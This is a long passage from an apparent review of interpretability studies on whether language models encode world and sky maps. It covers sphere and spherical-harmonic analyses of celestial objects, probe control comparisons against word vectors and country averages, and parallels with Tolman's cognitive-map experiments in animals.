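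d² = β₁(Δx)² + β₂(Δy)² + β₃(Δz)² + β₄(ΔRA)² + β₅(ΔDec)² + error,

where Δ is the difference between the two objects and RA and Dec are right ascension and declination. They worked in the top eight components, averaged each object over its prompts and scaled every coordinate to the same variance. A spherical layout should give weight to the first three terms, and a flat chart to the last two.

Declination can't distinguish the flat chart from the sphere, because it is almost identical to z, its sine. The regression could split the weight between these two terms in almost any way, so the researchers added their coefficients and ignored the sum when comparing the layouts. Only right ascension is distinctive to the flat chart. Alpheratz and Scheat, two corners of the Great Square, are 14° apart in the sky, but their right ascensions are 2° and 346°, so a flat chart puts them at opposite edges.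 If the models used such a chart, pairs like this one would have very different activations and β₄ would be clearly positive. Instead, β₄ was at or below zero, while the sphere's x and y terms stayed strong.

This is better evidence than a probe score, because a probe for right ascension, like one for longitude, would do fairly well on a pure sphere. The regression on distances has only five weights, whereas a probe has one for every entry of the activation, so the regression is much less able to fit a chart that isn't there. However, the result covers only the top eight components. The models can write out an object's right ascension when asked, so they must compute it in some form then.

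A cylinder would also pass this test, but Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not include one. Its circular axes would predict the sphere's x and y with an R² of 0.93 for evenly spread objects, so a decoding score of 0.85 can't distinguish the two shapes. Comparing stars on opposite sides of the pole could distinguish them. Schedar, in Cassiopeia, and Alioth, in the Big Dipper, are about 68° apart, with Polaris between them. The straight line between them is 1.1 radii long on a sphere and 2 radii long on a cylinder. Both are among the brightest stars in the northern sky, whereas the same test on Earth would have to use obscure Arctic towns.

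The models might instead contain a three-dimensional map, with nearby stars close to the centre and remote ones far out. Distances to the stars in the set differ by a factor of about a thousand, so such a map would have to compress them. Berdnikov and Liokumovich checked whether an object's distance from the centre of the recovered sphere correlated with its real distance. The correlations were weak and differed in direction between models, and only Llama-3.3's passed the usual threshold for significance, by a small margin. The type of object had a more consistent effect, with constellations lying further out than stars. Objects that appear more often in text, especially constellations, tended to lie slightly closer in. The radius therefore seems to reflect how people write about objects in the sky more than their physical distance.

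### Accurate coordinates without a clear sphere

gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was the exception among the seven models. Its top eight components revealed little about position. But when Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked it for coordinates and let it reason first, it placed more than 70% of the stars, galaxies and other non-constellation objects within 1° of their true position. The other reasoning models in the set were about as accurate.

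OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a special format for conversations, so raw unfinished sentences might have worked poorly as prompts. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich put the prompts in that format, the sphere became even harder to decode.

Part of the anomaly may come from looking at only eight components. Storan and colleagues used 16 and averaged over the prompts, and their regression reached an R² of 0.63 for gpt-oss, compared with 0.84 to 0.93 for the other six models. They scored the regression on the same objects they had fitted it to, which inflates all the figures, but 16 random components would explain only about 9% of the variance. So the activations of gpt-oss contain information about position, but they aren't organized by it, since the angle between two objects explained only 7% of the variation in how similar their activations were.

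The same question applies to the other models, though less obviously. Their sphere is accurate to 12° at best and their written answers to about 1°, so the answers can't come from the sphere alone. A model could recall each star's coordinates separately, without using a map. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open how, if at all, the models use the sphere.

### The theorem for the sphere

Berdnikov and Liokumovich also asked whether word statistics could explain their sphere, since Karkada and colleagues had used them to explain the circle of months. Storan and colleagues answered with a theorem about word embeddings, in which a sphere gives spherical harmonics instead of the sine and cosine waves that a ring gives.

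Harmonics are grouped by degree, with 2ℓ + 1 of them in degree ℓ. The three of degree 1 are x, y and z, and each rises steadily from one side of the sphere to the other. The five of degree 2 are, up to scale, xy, yz, zx, x² − y² and 3z² − 1. They rise and fall twice on the way round the sphere, and each has the same value at opposite points because the signs cancel, as in (−x)(−y) = xy. There are seven harmonics of degree 3.

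Let t be the cosine of the angle between two objects and C(t) the normalised co-occurrence of their names. The theorem assumes that this angle is the only thing C depends on and that the objects cover the sky evenly. Each component of degree ℓ then has a variance proportional to

c_ℓ = ½ ∫ C(t) P_ℓ(t) dt,

with the integral running from −1 to 1. P_ℓ is a fixed polynomial, with P₁(t) = t and P₂(t) = (3t² − 1)/2. The formula measures how much of the curve C has the shape typical of degree ℓ. It contains nothing that distinguishes one harmonic from another of the same degree, so their variances are equal. The components should therefore arrive in blocks of three, five and seven, provided that c_ℓ falls as the degree rises.

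Suppose that C(t) = e^(3t). Relative to its peak, similarity then drops to 67% at 30°, 22% at 60° and 5% at 90°. The three components of degree 1 each hold 13% of the variance, the five of degree 2 hold 6.5% each and the seven of degree 3 hold 2.5% each. A plot of the top three components would be a perfect globe but would leave out 60% of the variance.

### Blocks of harmonics in Mistral Large 2

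Storan and colleagues tested this on the published activations, which contain the top 16 components of each layer. They averaged each object's activations over the 25 prompts and gave less weight to objects in crowded parts of the sky, to come closer to the even coverage that the theorem assumes. For each model they chose the layer from which position was easiest to decode, which was layer 72 in Mistral Large 2.

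The angle between two objects explained 49% of the variation in how similar their activations were, compared with 0.2% after shuffling the objects' positions. The theorem's assumption therefore holds only roughly. About half of the variation has other causes, presumably including the difference between stars and constellations.

The components nevertheless came in the predicted order. The first four resembled degree 1 most, the next four resembled degree 2, and then degree 3 appeared. The theorem predicts blocks of three and five, and Storan and colleagues attribute the extra component in the first block to the direction that separates stars from constellations. They found a similar order in five of the seven models, while Mixtral-8x22B was a borderline case and the order in gpt-oss was scrambled.

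Because the sphere was spread over four components, they searched those four for the three-dimensional subspace that best matched x, y and z, then rotated it to align with the true sky. The cosine of the angle between each object's predicted and recovered positions averaged 0.92. For degree 2, they searched components 5 to 12 for the best five-dimensional subspace, and the average cosine was 0.73.

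This search finds some agreement even in noise. With 188 objects there are at most 187 components, and together they can reproduce any pattern, so a search through all of them would find a perfect sphere in shuffled data. Searching fewer components produces less chance agreement. On average, five random components contain 2.7% of the variance of any given harmonic, and eight contain 4.3%. A null comparison that shuffled the objects but skipped the search would therefore underestimate the agreement expected by chance. Storan and colleagues repeated the search for every shuffle and got averages of 0.12 for degree 1 and 0.17 for degree 2. Their results on the unshuffled data are far above both averages.

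Shuffling is still an easy null to beat. For evenly spread objects, positions on a cylinder match positions on a sphere with an average cosine of 0.99, so the figure of 0.92 doesn't rule out a cylinder.

### Four astronomy guides out of 24

Storan and colleagues computed co-occurrence statistics from old astronomy books to find out whether text alone contains the pattern. They started with 24 public-domain books and kept four, including *A Field Book of the Stars* (1907) and *Astronomy with an Opera-Glass* (1888). The four contain 131,000 tokens and mention 39 of the objects often enough to analyze. The top three components of the co-occurrence table matched the objects' positions in the sky with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions.

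They had reason to be selective, because many astronomy books are organised around mythology or the use of telescopes, and only some move from each object to its neighbours. A sample of Wikipedia 130 times as large as the four guides showed no relation between co-occurrence and position, partly because the words "peacock" and "mimosa" usually don't refer to stars.

But the criterion for selecting books was almost the same as the result being tested. They kept a book if its co-occurrence table correlated significantly with the cosine of the angle between objects. That cosine is x₁x₂ + y₁y₂ + z₁z₂, which gives the same table of similarities as the degree 1 harmonics. They then tested whether the top components of the selected books' table were the degree 1 harmonics. A book whose counts fit this pattern by chance was more likely to be selected, and the same chance fit then raised its score.

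*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) calls this double dipping, which means using the same dataset both to select and to analyse. In a simulation published by MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, a region chosen for its strong response in one condition showed a significant difference between two conditions that the researchers had made identical. The difference disappeared when they chose the region using independent data.

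Chance can't fully explain the guides' results. If none of the 24 books reflected the sky, about one should have passed at the 5% level. Four passed, all with p-values of about 0.01 or less. The size of the effect is less certain, because the shuffled figure of 0.22 comes from the four books after selection. A fair null would require shuffling the positions, reapplying the criterion to all 24 books, combining those that passed and then measuring the match. Alternatively, one could select books using half of the objects and test them on the other half.

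The degree 2 pattern is a cleaner test because the criterion does not directly favour it. Its average cosine in the guides was 0.39, just above 0.35, the cutoff for the top 5% of shuffles. The guides are therefore good evidence that some writing about the sky carries its layout, but only weak evidence that such writing carries the higher harmonics.

Storan and colleagues suggest that the model's pattern is sharper because the model was trained on more such text. They simulated larger collections of guides and found that the match would reach 0.92 at 32 to 64 times the size. A large model's training data could plausibly contain that much. But they treated the similarities measured in the selected books as the true values, so any exaggeration from the selection would make their estimate of the amount of text needed too low.

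### What the two papers disagree about

The coordinates x, y and z are themselves spherical harmonics, so Storan and colleagues draw a misleading contrast when they say that the representation "is not a sphere" but consists of spherical harmonics. Berdnikov and Liokumovich fitted a regression to a target of three numbers, so it could only return a round or distorted sphere. The degree-2 components were largely in the same eight-dimensional space, but they did not help the regression predict that target.

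Adding those components bends the surface without tearing it or joining separate parts. Degree 1 already gives every point of the sky its own position, and extra coordinates can't make two different points coincide. If the extra coordinates also vary smoothly, the result is still topologically a sphere, closed and without an edge, as a dented ball is. With 188 noisy points, the shape of the surface between them has to be inferred, and both papers make this inference.

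They differ over metric shape, specifically the straight-line distances between activations. The table uses the illustrative similarity e^(3t) from above and gives each distance as a percentage of the largest.

| Angle between two objects | Degree 1 only | All degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 26% | 58% |
| 60° | 50% | 88% |
| 90° | 71% | 98% |
| 180° | 100% | 100% |

On the round sphere, opposite points are much further apart than points a quarter of the way round. With all degrees included, the two distances are nearly equal, so the activations would show that two objects are far apart in the sky but hardly how far.

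*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) separates these two kinds of sameness. In GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in almost perfect order, so the curve has the topology of a timeline. But distances along it don't match intervals on the calendar, because recent years are further apart. The distances do match intervals on a logarithmic scale of years before 2019, when OpenAI released the model.

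Modell and colleagues prove that if the similarity of nearby points depends only on the distance between them, the length of any path along the surface is proportional to the length of the corresponding path in the world. In the ideal case of the theorem for the sphere, distances along the sky's bent surface would therefore have the same proportions as on a round globe, and only straight-line distances through the surrounding space would differ. In the real activations, angle explains about half of the variation in similarity, so this can hold only approximately.

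The bending may also be useful to a model. Each layer begins with linear operations on the residual stream, and any weighted sum of x, y and z rises from one side of the sky to the other, so it can pick out a hemisphere but not a constellation. Adding harmonics of degree 2 and 3 allows narrower peaks, so a later layer could respond to one region of the sky, much as mixtures of Modell's functions picked out individual US states. Neither sky paper tested whether any layer does this.

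## Control comparisons: chance, word statistics and country labels

A linear probe can score well on place names because of chance, clues in the names, information about which country each place is in, or an actual map in the model. Control comparisons estimate how much of the score the first three could explain. The controls that are easiest to run rule out the least, so it makes sense to start with them.

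### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest control is to shuffle the coordinates among the places and refit the probe. When Wu and colleagues did this with their 45 cities, R² fell to nearly zero. That rules out chance, but almost any real signal would pass this test. After shuffling, the training places carry no information about the test places, so even a very flexible probe can't generalise to them.

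Shuffling is a harder test when the same items appear in both the training and the test data, because a probe can then memorise them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes for parts of speech, where the same words keep recurring. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence, and called the prediction of these tags a control task. Since the tags are random, the probe has to memorise them word by word. They then defined

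selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On vectors from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags but made the probe much better at memorising, so the second probe's success is weaker evidence about ELMo.

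Each name normally occurs only once in a list of places, so no test name can be memorised from the training data. Memorisation would become possible again if a study put each name into several sentences and then split the sentences, rather than the names, between training and test. Berdnikov and Liokumovich used 25 sentences for each object in the sky and avoided this problem by leaving out all of an object's sentences together.

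Countries do recur in a list of places. A geographic control task could therefore move whole countries at random, so that, for example, Norway's towns keep their layout but lie where Uganda is, and Uganda's lie where Peru is. A probe that read unrelated country labels would do about as well on this scrambled world as on the real one, because a wrong position for Norway is no harder to learn than the right one. If the activations place neighbouring countries close together, the real world should be easier for the probe to learn. The difference between the two R² values would be a selectivity score for the arrangement of countries. A small difference wouldn't prove that there is no map, since the activations could contain labels as well as a map, but a large one would be hard to explain by labels alone. None of the studies discussed here reports this comparison.

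*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because they give a word like "love" the same random tag every time it appears, although in real text it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, and because the best model for such a task is one that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case in which a control task was misleading. A prompt-based probe got 74% of the random tags right, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. Vectors that clearly identify each word make any word-by-word task easy, so a high control score can come from the representation as well as from the probe.

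### Untrained networks

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that linear probes on a randomly initialised network predicted the state of the squares on an Othello board better than chance, since a random mixture of the moves still contains information about them. An untrained network thus gives an idea of how much a probe can get from the input alone.

Garg measured this more directly for Othello, where each move places a disc and can flip some of the opponent's. A formula that uses only who placed each disc, ignoring flips, gets 80% of the squares right. A linear probe that reads black and white discs from a trained network gets 74%, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. When the labels are changed to "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move, the probe gets 99% and the formula gets 81%. The researcher's choice of target mattered as much here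 as it does for flat maps and globes.

Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, applied the idea to Gurnee and Tegmark's list of places and drew a rough world map from an untrained network. The network's input included each place's coordinates, with noise that shifted them by about 5° or less on average, and many irrelevant random numbers. The experiment shows that a random projection preserves location when the input already contains it. This supports their broader argument that meaningful patterns inside a model are unsurprising and no sign of general intelligence, but it is a weak control for Llama-2, which received only names.

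A closer control would feed the names to an untrained copy of Llama-2. Its random vectors for "Iowa" and "Punjab" would still differ, so a probe trained on thousands of names should score well above zero. Garg's baseline, which reached an R² of 0.61 for world places from spelling alone, suggests roughly how high that score might be.

A probe can be almost as accurate on an untrained network as on a trained one. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that took ELMo's trained word vectors as input. Selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. The probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words, which the accuracy figures alone don't show.

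### Equal numbers of features

Each activation in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 entries, while a typical static word embedding has 300. A longer vector can give the probe more information to combine, even when the probe is scored on held-out places, so a fair comparison needs vectors of equal length.

Barenholtz therefore cut the transformers' activations to their 300 largest principal components before comparing them with word vectors. This lowered R² by at most 0.02 for both Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B. Pythia-2.8B's R² fell from 0.76 to 0.74 for latitude and from 0.79 to 0.78 for longitude. The number of features therefore explains very little of the transformers' lead over word vectors.

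### Holding out whole regions

A random split leaves most test places with neighbours in the training data. Holding out one country at a time removes the nearest neighbours, and Gurnee and Tegmark's probes still placed the held-out countries in roughly the right direction. Holding out a whole continent also removes most of the regional clues. Barenholtz did this for five continents in turn, and the table gives the median errors in degrees of latitude and longitude.

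| Held out | GloVe word vectors | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 24.7 / 32.9 | 19.5 / 16.9 |
| Americas | 19.1 / 141.9 | 26.6 / 152.5 |
| Asia | 12.0 / 76.9 | 6.5 / 70.3 |
| Europe | 37.8 / 38.7 | 34.4 / 23.6 |
| Oceania | 61.2 / 168.2 | 54.4 / 147.8 |
| Random places | 12 / 34 | 3 / 8 |

Pooled over the five continents, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude with Llama-2, and −0.52 and −0.89 with GloVe. A probe that always guessed the average of its training places would also score below zero. If the missing continent holds a share w of all the places and its mean lies a distance d from the overall mean, that guess lies d/(1 − w) from the continent's mean. The Americas hold 31% of the places, so the guess is 1.44d from their mean. With rough mean positions for the five continents, this gives an R² of about −0.3 for latitude and −0.65 for longitude. Llama-2 did slightly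 better than this guess for latitude and no better for longitude.

This is still a failure, but a model with a perfect globe could fail in the same way. Suppose that the activations contained exactly x, y and z, and that a probe learned longitude from places spread evenly along one parallel from 0° to 180° east. The best linear formula would be

predicted longitude = 90° − 73° × cos λ,

where λ is the true longitude. New York, at 74° west, would come out at 70° east, an error of 144°. The median error for the Americas with Llama-2 was 153°. Longitude is not a linear function of a globe's coordinates, so a formula that approximates it well on one side of the Earth goes badly wrong on the other.

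A purely flat code would pass the test, because its two axes run through every continent in the same way. The result is therefore evidence against a clean flat map in Llama-2. It doesn't test for a globe, because Barenholtz used only latitude and longitude as targets. Testing for a globe would mean holding out continents with x, y and z coordinates as the targets, since a formula that recovers these coordinates from a globe code on four continents would also work on the fifth.

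The probe may also be at fault. Because it can use thousands of entries, many different formulas fit four continents about equally well. Ridge regression picks one with small weights, and that formula may depend on regional labels that do not apply to the fifth continent. The results were best where the probe didn't have to extrapolate. Asia lies between the other continents in latitude, and Llama-2's median latitude error there was only 6.5°.

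### Maps from newspapers

The controls so far don't test for ordinary word associations, which are harder to rule out because they contain geographic information. When jacob_drori posted his globe, the commenter gabrielrecc suspected that very simple models would produce something similar from associations between nearby place names, and he linked to work from 2009 as evidence.

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) took samples of three to five million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* and counted which words occurred in which paragraphs. They used latent semantic analysis, a standard compression method, to reduce the counts to 300 numbers per word. They then computed the similarity between every pair of 50 large US cities and used multidimensional scaling to place the cities on a plane. One axis correlated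 with longitude and the other with latitude, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.61 depending on the newspaper.

These correlations are low for a map. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, their average placements correlated with the true coordinates at 0.81 for longitude and 0.83 for latitude. But the newspaper map's layout came entirely from similarities between words, without any fitting to coordinates. It is therefore weak evidence for the distance claim, whereas a probe's map is evidence only for decoding. Like principal component analysis, the method does not fix the map's orientation, as Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledged.

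They also tried to read each coordinate directly from the 300 numbers by finding the single dimension that correlated best with it. The best correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.49, and they called the approach undesirable because nobody could know beforehand which dimension to use. They were right to distrust it, because with only 50 cities, the best of 300 random dimensions would typically reach a correlation of about 0.42.

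Newspaper articles often open with a city followed by its state, so Memphis and Nashville might seem similar only because "Tennessee" follows both. Louwerse and Zwaan checked this by counting how often two cities appeared within four or five words of each other in a trillion words of web text, a measure that doesn't involve state names. The correlations were 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude, similar to the lower newspaper results, although the web collection was about 250,000 times as large. Comparing the words that surround each city name evidently makes much better use of a small text than counting how often the names appear together.

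Later, *Reconstructing Maps from Text* described an experiment that tested which statistics a map requires by controlling which words occurred together. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) argued that a geographical map does not strictly require any spatial computation.

### Word vectors against early language models

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) compares word statistics with language models by fitting probes to both to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people. The word statistics came from static word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The language models were GPT-2 and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, which were given each city's name in sentences such as "He lives in X".

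They compared each probe's average error in kilometres with the error after shuffling the coordinates, and reported

probe error reduction = 1 − error on the true coordinates / error on shuffled coordinates,

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than the shuffled version.

| Vectors | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| BERT, base | 0.45 | 0.48 |
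| BERT, large | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| RoBERTa, base | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa, large | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Only the large BERT model beat word2vec with a linear probe, and none of the models did with a nonlinear probe. All the maps had average errors of 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres for cities and countries. Liétard and colleagues described them as fairly accurate about the continent but not precise.

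They also compared the vectors without fitting a probe. In word2vec, the average cosine similarity was 0.51 for cities in the same country and 0.24 for cities in different countries. In GPT-2, the figures were 0.90 and 0.89. Almost all of GPT-2's activations are similar by this measure, so the raw distances contain little geographic information, even though a probe can extract some from the activations.

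The larger version of each model gave better maps, and much larger models later overtook the word vectors. Barenholtz says that Gurnee and Tegmark dismissed the 2021 result as limited to small models and a few hundred cities. The models were small, but the cities numbered in the thousands. Gurnee and Tegmark did not run static embeddings on their own data, so nobody knew how much better Llama-2's map was than one built from static embeddings.

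### Word vectors and entity vectors against Llama-2

Barenholtz ran that comparison on the original 39,585 places, with the original split and the same kind of ridge probe. He represented each place name by averaging the GloVe, word2vec or fastText vectors of its words. On held-out places, the probes reached an R², averaged over latitude and longitude, of 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with word2vec and 0.59 with fastText. The published figure for Llama-2-7B is 0.88.

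Averaged word vectors explain over half of the variance, which is a lot for a method that ignores word order, but they do no better than Garg's spelling baseline of 0.61. That baseline used no text beyond the names, though it could choose among several decoders, some of them nonlinear. A probe trained on thousands of names can learn that "Iowa" in a name means the middle of the United States, whether or not the vector for "Iowa" encodes what Iowa is near. The score for averaged word vectors therefore reflects both what words mean and which words the names share. Repeating the test with a random vector for each word would separate these two effects.

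Some of the signal does come from the vectors' associations. Barenholtz searched the GloVe vocabulary for words whose similarity to a place name changes with the place's position. Names of eastern places are more similar to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places to "ucla" and "purdue", which are American universities. Names more similar to "dengue" tend to belong to places farther south. Similarity to the strongest of these words, none of which specifies a location, correlates with a coordinate at up to 0.45.

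Averaged word vectors can't distinguish places that share a name. Barenholtz avoided this problem by using Wikipedia2Vec, which also has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles it links with. These entity vectors are static too, and exist for 89% of the places. The table compares all the methods on the 5,984 test places that have an entity vector. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting each country's average from both.

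| Vectors | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.12 / 0.08 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 / 0.09 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
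| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

Measured by R², the entity vectors match Pythia and come within 0.11 of Llama-2. This shows that fixed associations can encode most of the decodable geography once it is known which place a name refers to. A transformer has to work that out from the tokens alone, whereas the entity vectors come already matched to the right article. They were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the list of places. Barenholtz grants both points and presents the entity vectors as an existence proof, not as a fair competitor.

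Pythia and the entity vectors have the same R², but Pythia's median error is 1,192 kilometres and the entity vectors' is about twice that. The R² values can match because R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large errors count for more than many moderate ones. Pythia presumably places most names fairly well and gets some badly wrong, perhaps by mistaking one place for another, while the entity vectors are moderately wrong about most. Llama-2's median error is less than a third of the entity vectors', and the static baselines don't account for that advantage in precision.

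Llama-2's lead also depends on its layers processing the name. Averaging its input vectors for a name's tokens, before any layer has run, gives an R² of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as averaged word vectors.

To see how much the two kinds of representation overlap, Barenholtz predicted Llama-2's activations from the static word vectors and subtracted the predictions. This removed at most a third of the activations' variance but cut the R² for coordinates from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions made almost no difference. Most of the location information the probe finds in Llama-2 is therefore linearly related to information in the word vectors. That shared information could be a map, or just which country each place is in.

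### Predicting from the country alone

The last control takes the correct country of each test place and predicts the average position of that country's training places, without using a language model or word statistics. On the world dataset, its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2-7B's.

Six towns are enough to show that country averages alone can give a high R² for latitude. Oslo and Tromsø lie at about 60° and 70° north, Cairo and Aswan at 30° and 24°, and Kampala and Gulu at 0° and 3°. Using the country averages, the prediction is 65° for both Norwegian towns, 27° for both Egyptian ones and 1.5° for both Ugandan ones. The squared errors add up to 72.5 and the squared deviations from the overall mean to about 4,157, so R² is 1 − 72.5/4,157, or 0.98. Yet the predictions place Oslo some 550 kilometres too far north and at the same latitude as Tromsø.

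The same is true at world scale. Differences between countries account for 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% of the variance in longitude, so a probe can reach nearly the maximum R² without any information about where places lie within a country. An R² of 0.88, or even 0.95, could therefore come from the country code described at the start.

That does not show that the country code is the right description of Llama-2. The predictor is given the correct country and the average position of every country, while Llama-2 has to identify the place first. The 0.96 is the most that perfect country labels could explain. Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, and R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The rise means only that the predictions contained more noise than useful detail within countries.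 They may still have contained some useful detail, because averaging by true country removes errors along with any such detail.

Newer models' written answers show a similar drop in accuracy from countries to cities. *GPSBench* (2026) reports that models identified the country for a set of coordinates 59 to 97% of the time, the state or province 26 to 73% and the exact city 1 to 23%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best on cities, identified 97% of the countries. Models that knew countries but had no map inside them could produce this pattern, but so could models with a slightly imprecise map, since an error of 50 kilometres usually leaves the country right and the city wrong.

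### Order within countries

Country labels can't separate places within the same country, so within-country comparisons are the place to look for a map. Barenholtz's within-country correlations are low for every representation, and he concludes that the transformers' advantage comes mostly from sorting places into the right country.

The correlations understate what the activations contain because ridge regression fits the probe mainly to minimize total squared error, and differences within countries contribute only 3 or 4% of the variance. A direction that sorts towns from north to south within each country but slightly blurs the differences between countries will increase the total error, so the probe gives it little weight.

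One of Barenholtz's own analyses supports this. He removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the country, and fitted a new probe to the remainder. Its overall R² was only about 0.01, which was unavoidable once the country information was gone. But its correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, and Pythia's rose to 0.47 and 0.49. The low R² is consistent with these correlations, since a correlation of 0.55 explains about 30% of the variance within countries, which is roughly 1% of the total variance.

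Gurnee and Tegmark's separate probe for the United States also suggests that the model encodes more than country labels. Fitted only to American places, it reached an R² of 0.80 with the same Llama-2-7B. Some of that comes from names that mention a state, and the spelling baseline for those places is 0.46, but the rest reflects layout within a single country, which a world probe hardly registers. That layout could still consist of state labels. Testing this would require a predictor that receives only the state, like the control used for countries.

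Fixed word associations also account for part of Llama-2's order within countries. When Barenholtz also removed the part of the activations that static vectors could predict beyond the country, the correlations fell from 0.55 and 0.53 to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing an equal amount of variance in random directions left them at 0.54 and 0.52. These averaged word vectors leave most of the order unexplained, though richer associations might explain more. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack world models, and he notes that the largest transformer he tested has only seven billion parameters.

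He suggests testing places whose locations conflict with what their names and neighbours would suggest. The name of London, Ontario, is strongly associated with England, so a model has to override that association to place the city correctly. Pairs of cities on either side of a border offer a similar test for country labels. Copenhagen and Malmö are in different countries but joined by a bridge. A code that recorded only the country would put them several hundred kilometres apart, whereas a blurred but continuous map would keep them about as close as two Danish towns the same distance apart.

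## What animal research learned about inferring maps

A zoologist watching a bee fly home has much the same problem as a researcher studying Llama-2's apparent spatial map. The behaviour fits a map, but something simpler may also explain it, and nobody can inspect the map directly. Experimenters have argued over such cases for eighty years, and several results that seemed to prove an animal had a map turned out to have other explanations.

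### The sunburst maze

In the 1940s, many psychologists thought that a rat in a maze learns only which movement to make at each point. Edward Tolman thought that it also learns where things are, and in 1948 he called this knowledge a cognitive map. If the usual route is blocked, a rat with a map should take the new path that leads to the food, while a rat that knows only a series of turns has no reason to prefer that path.

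Tolman and two colleagues had tested this in 1946. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) describes how 56 rats learned to cross a platform and follow a path with several right-angled bends to food. After five complete runs, the experimenters blocked the path and added 18 new ones that fanned out from the platform. One of them, path 6, led almost to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats whose choices counted, 19 ran to the end of path 6, and nine took the next most popular path. The experimenters analysed only 12 paths, so random choice would have put four or five rats on each.

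A lamp behind the food was the only light in the room, so a rat could have ended up on path 6 by walking towards the lamp. The scoring also favored path 6. The experimenters left out the six leftmost paths, which led away from the food, because they were shorter than the rest. When a rat chose one of those, they counted its second choice instead.

Later experimenters mostly failed to repeat the result. Duvelle and Grieves found 47 experiments in 13 studies, including the original, and animals chose the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of them. In 32% they preferred the paths next to the blocked one, and in 26% they had no clear preference. Some of the positive results came from people in virtual mazes, but when experimenters moved the light, the results suggested that the participants were following it. *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* describes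 one such maze, in which the light moved between training and test for one group.

One control resembles the untrained network of the previous section. Rats that had never walked the training route also tended to choose the paths next to it, as long as the route was still there, so the apparatus alone produced part of the pattern. Trained rats kept this preference even after the experimenters removed the route, which suggests that training had added something, perhaps just a habit of setting off in a certain direction.

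These results do not show that rats lack maps. A rat that suddenly faces 18 unfamiliar paths may explore them and ignore the food, whatever it knows about the layout. Duvelle and Grieves conclude only that the maze, on its own, is a poor demonstration of map use. The maze has kept its reputation despite the replications, half of which have fewer than ten citations, compared with more than 4,000 for Tolman's 1948 article.

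### Shortcuts without a map

Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps?*, listed three ways in which an animal could take an apparently new shortcut without a map.

The shortcut may not be new. An experimenter who starts watching a wild animal on Monday doesn't know where it went on Sunday.

The animal may also keep a running total of its own movements, which biologists call path integration. An ant that has walked 30 metres east and 40 metres north from its nest is 50 metres away, and can head straight back without recognising anything on the way.

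An animal may take a new route without using a map if it sees a familiar landmark from a new angle, goes towards it, and then continues as it learned before. Emil Menzel carried chimpanzees around an enclosure while someone hid food. The chimpanzees later collected the food by direct routes instead of retracing the experimenter's path. But they already knew the enclosure, so they could have walked to landmarks near each hiding place.

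Bennett found no experiment on insects, birds, rodents, primates or humans that excluded all three explanations. Even if we assume the shortcuts were new, none excluded both of the others. He proposed that researchers stop using the term "cognitive map", partly because they disagreed so much about its meaning. Tolman required a map to support new shortcuts, while the psychologist Charles Gallistel counted any representation of space as a map, so an animal that had memorised a single route would have one. The term "world model" is now used with a similar range of meanings.

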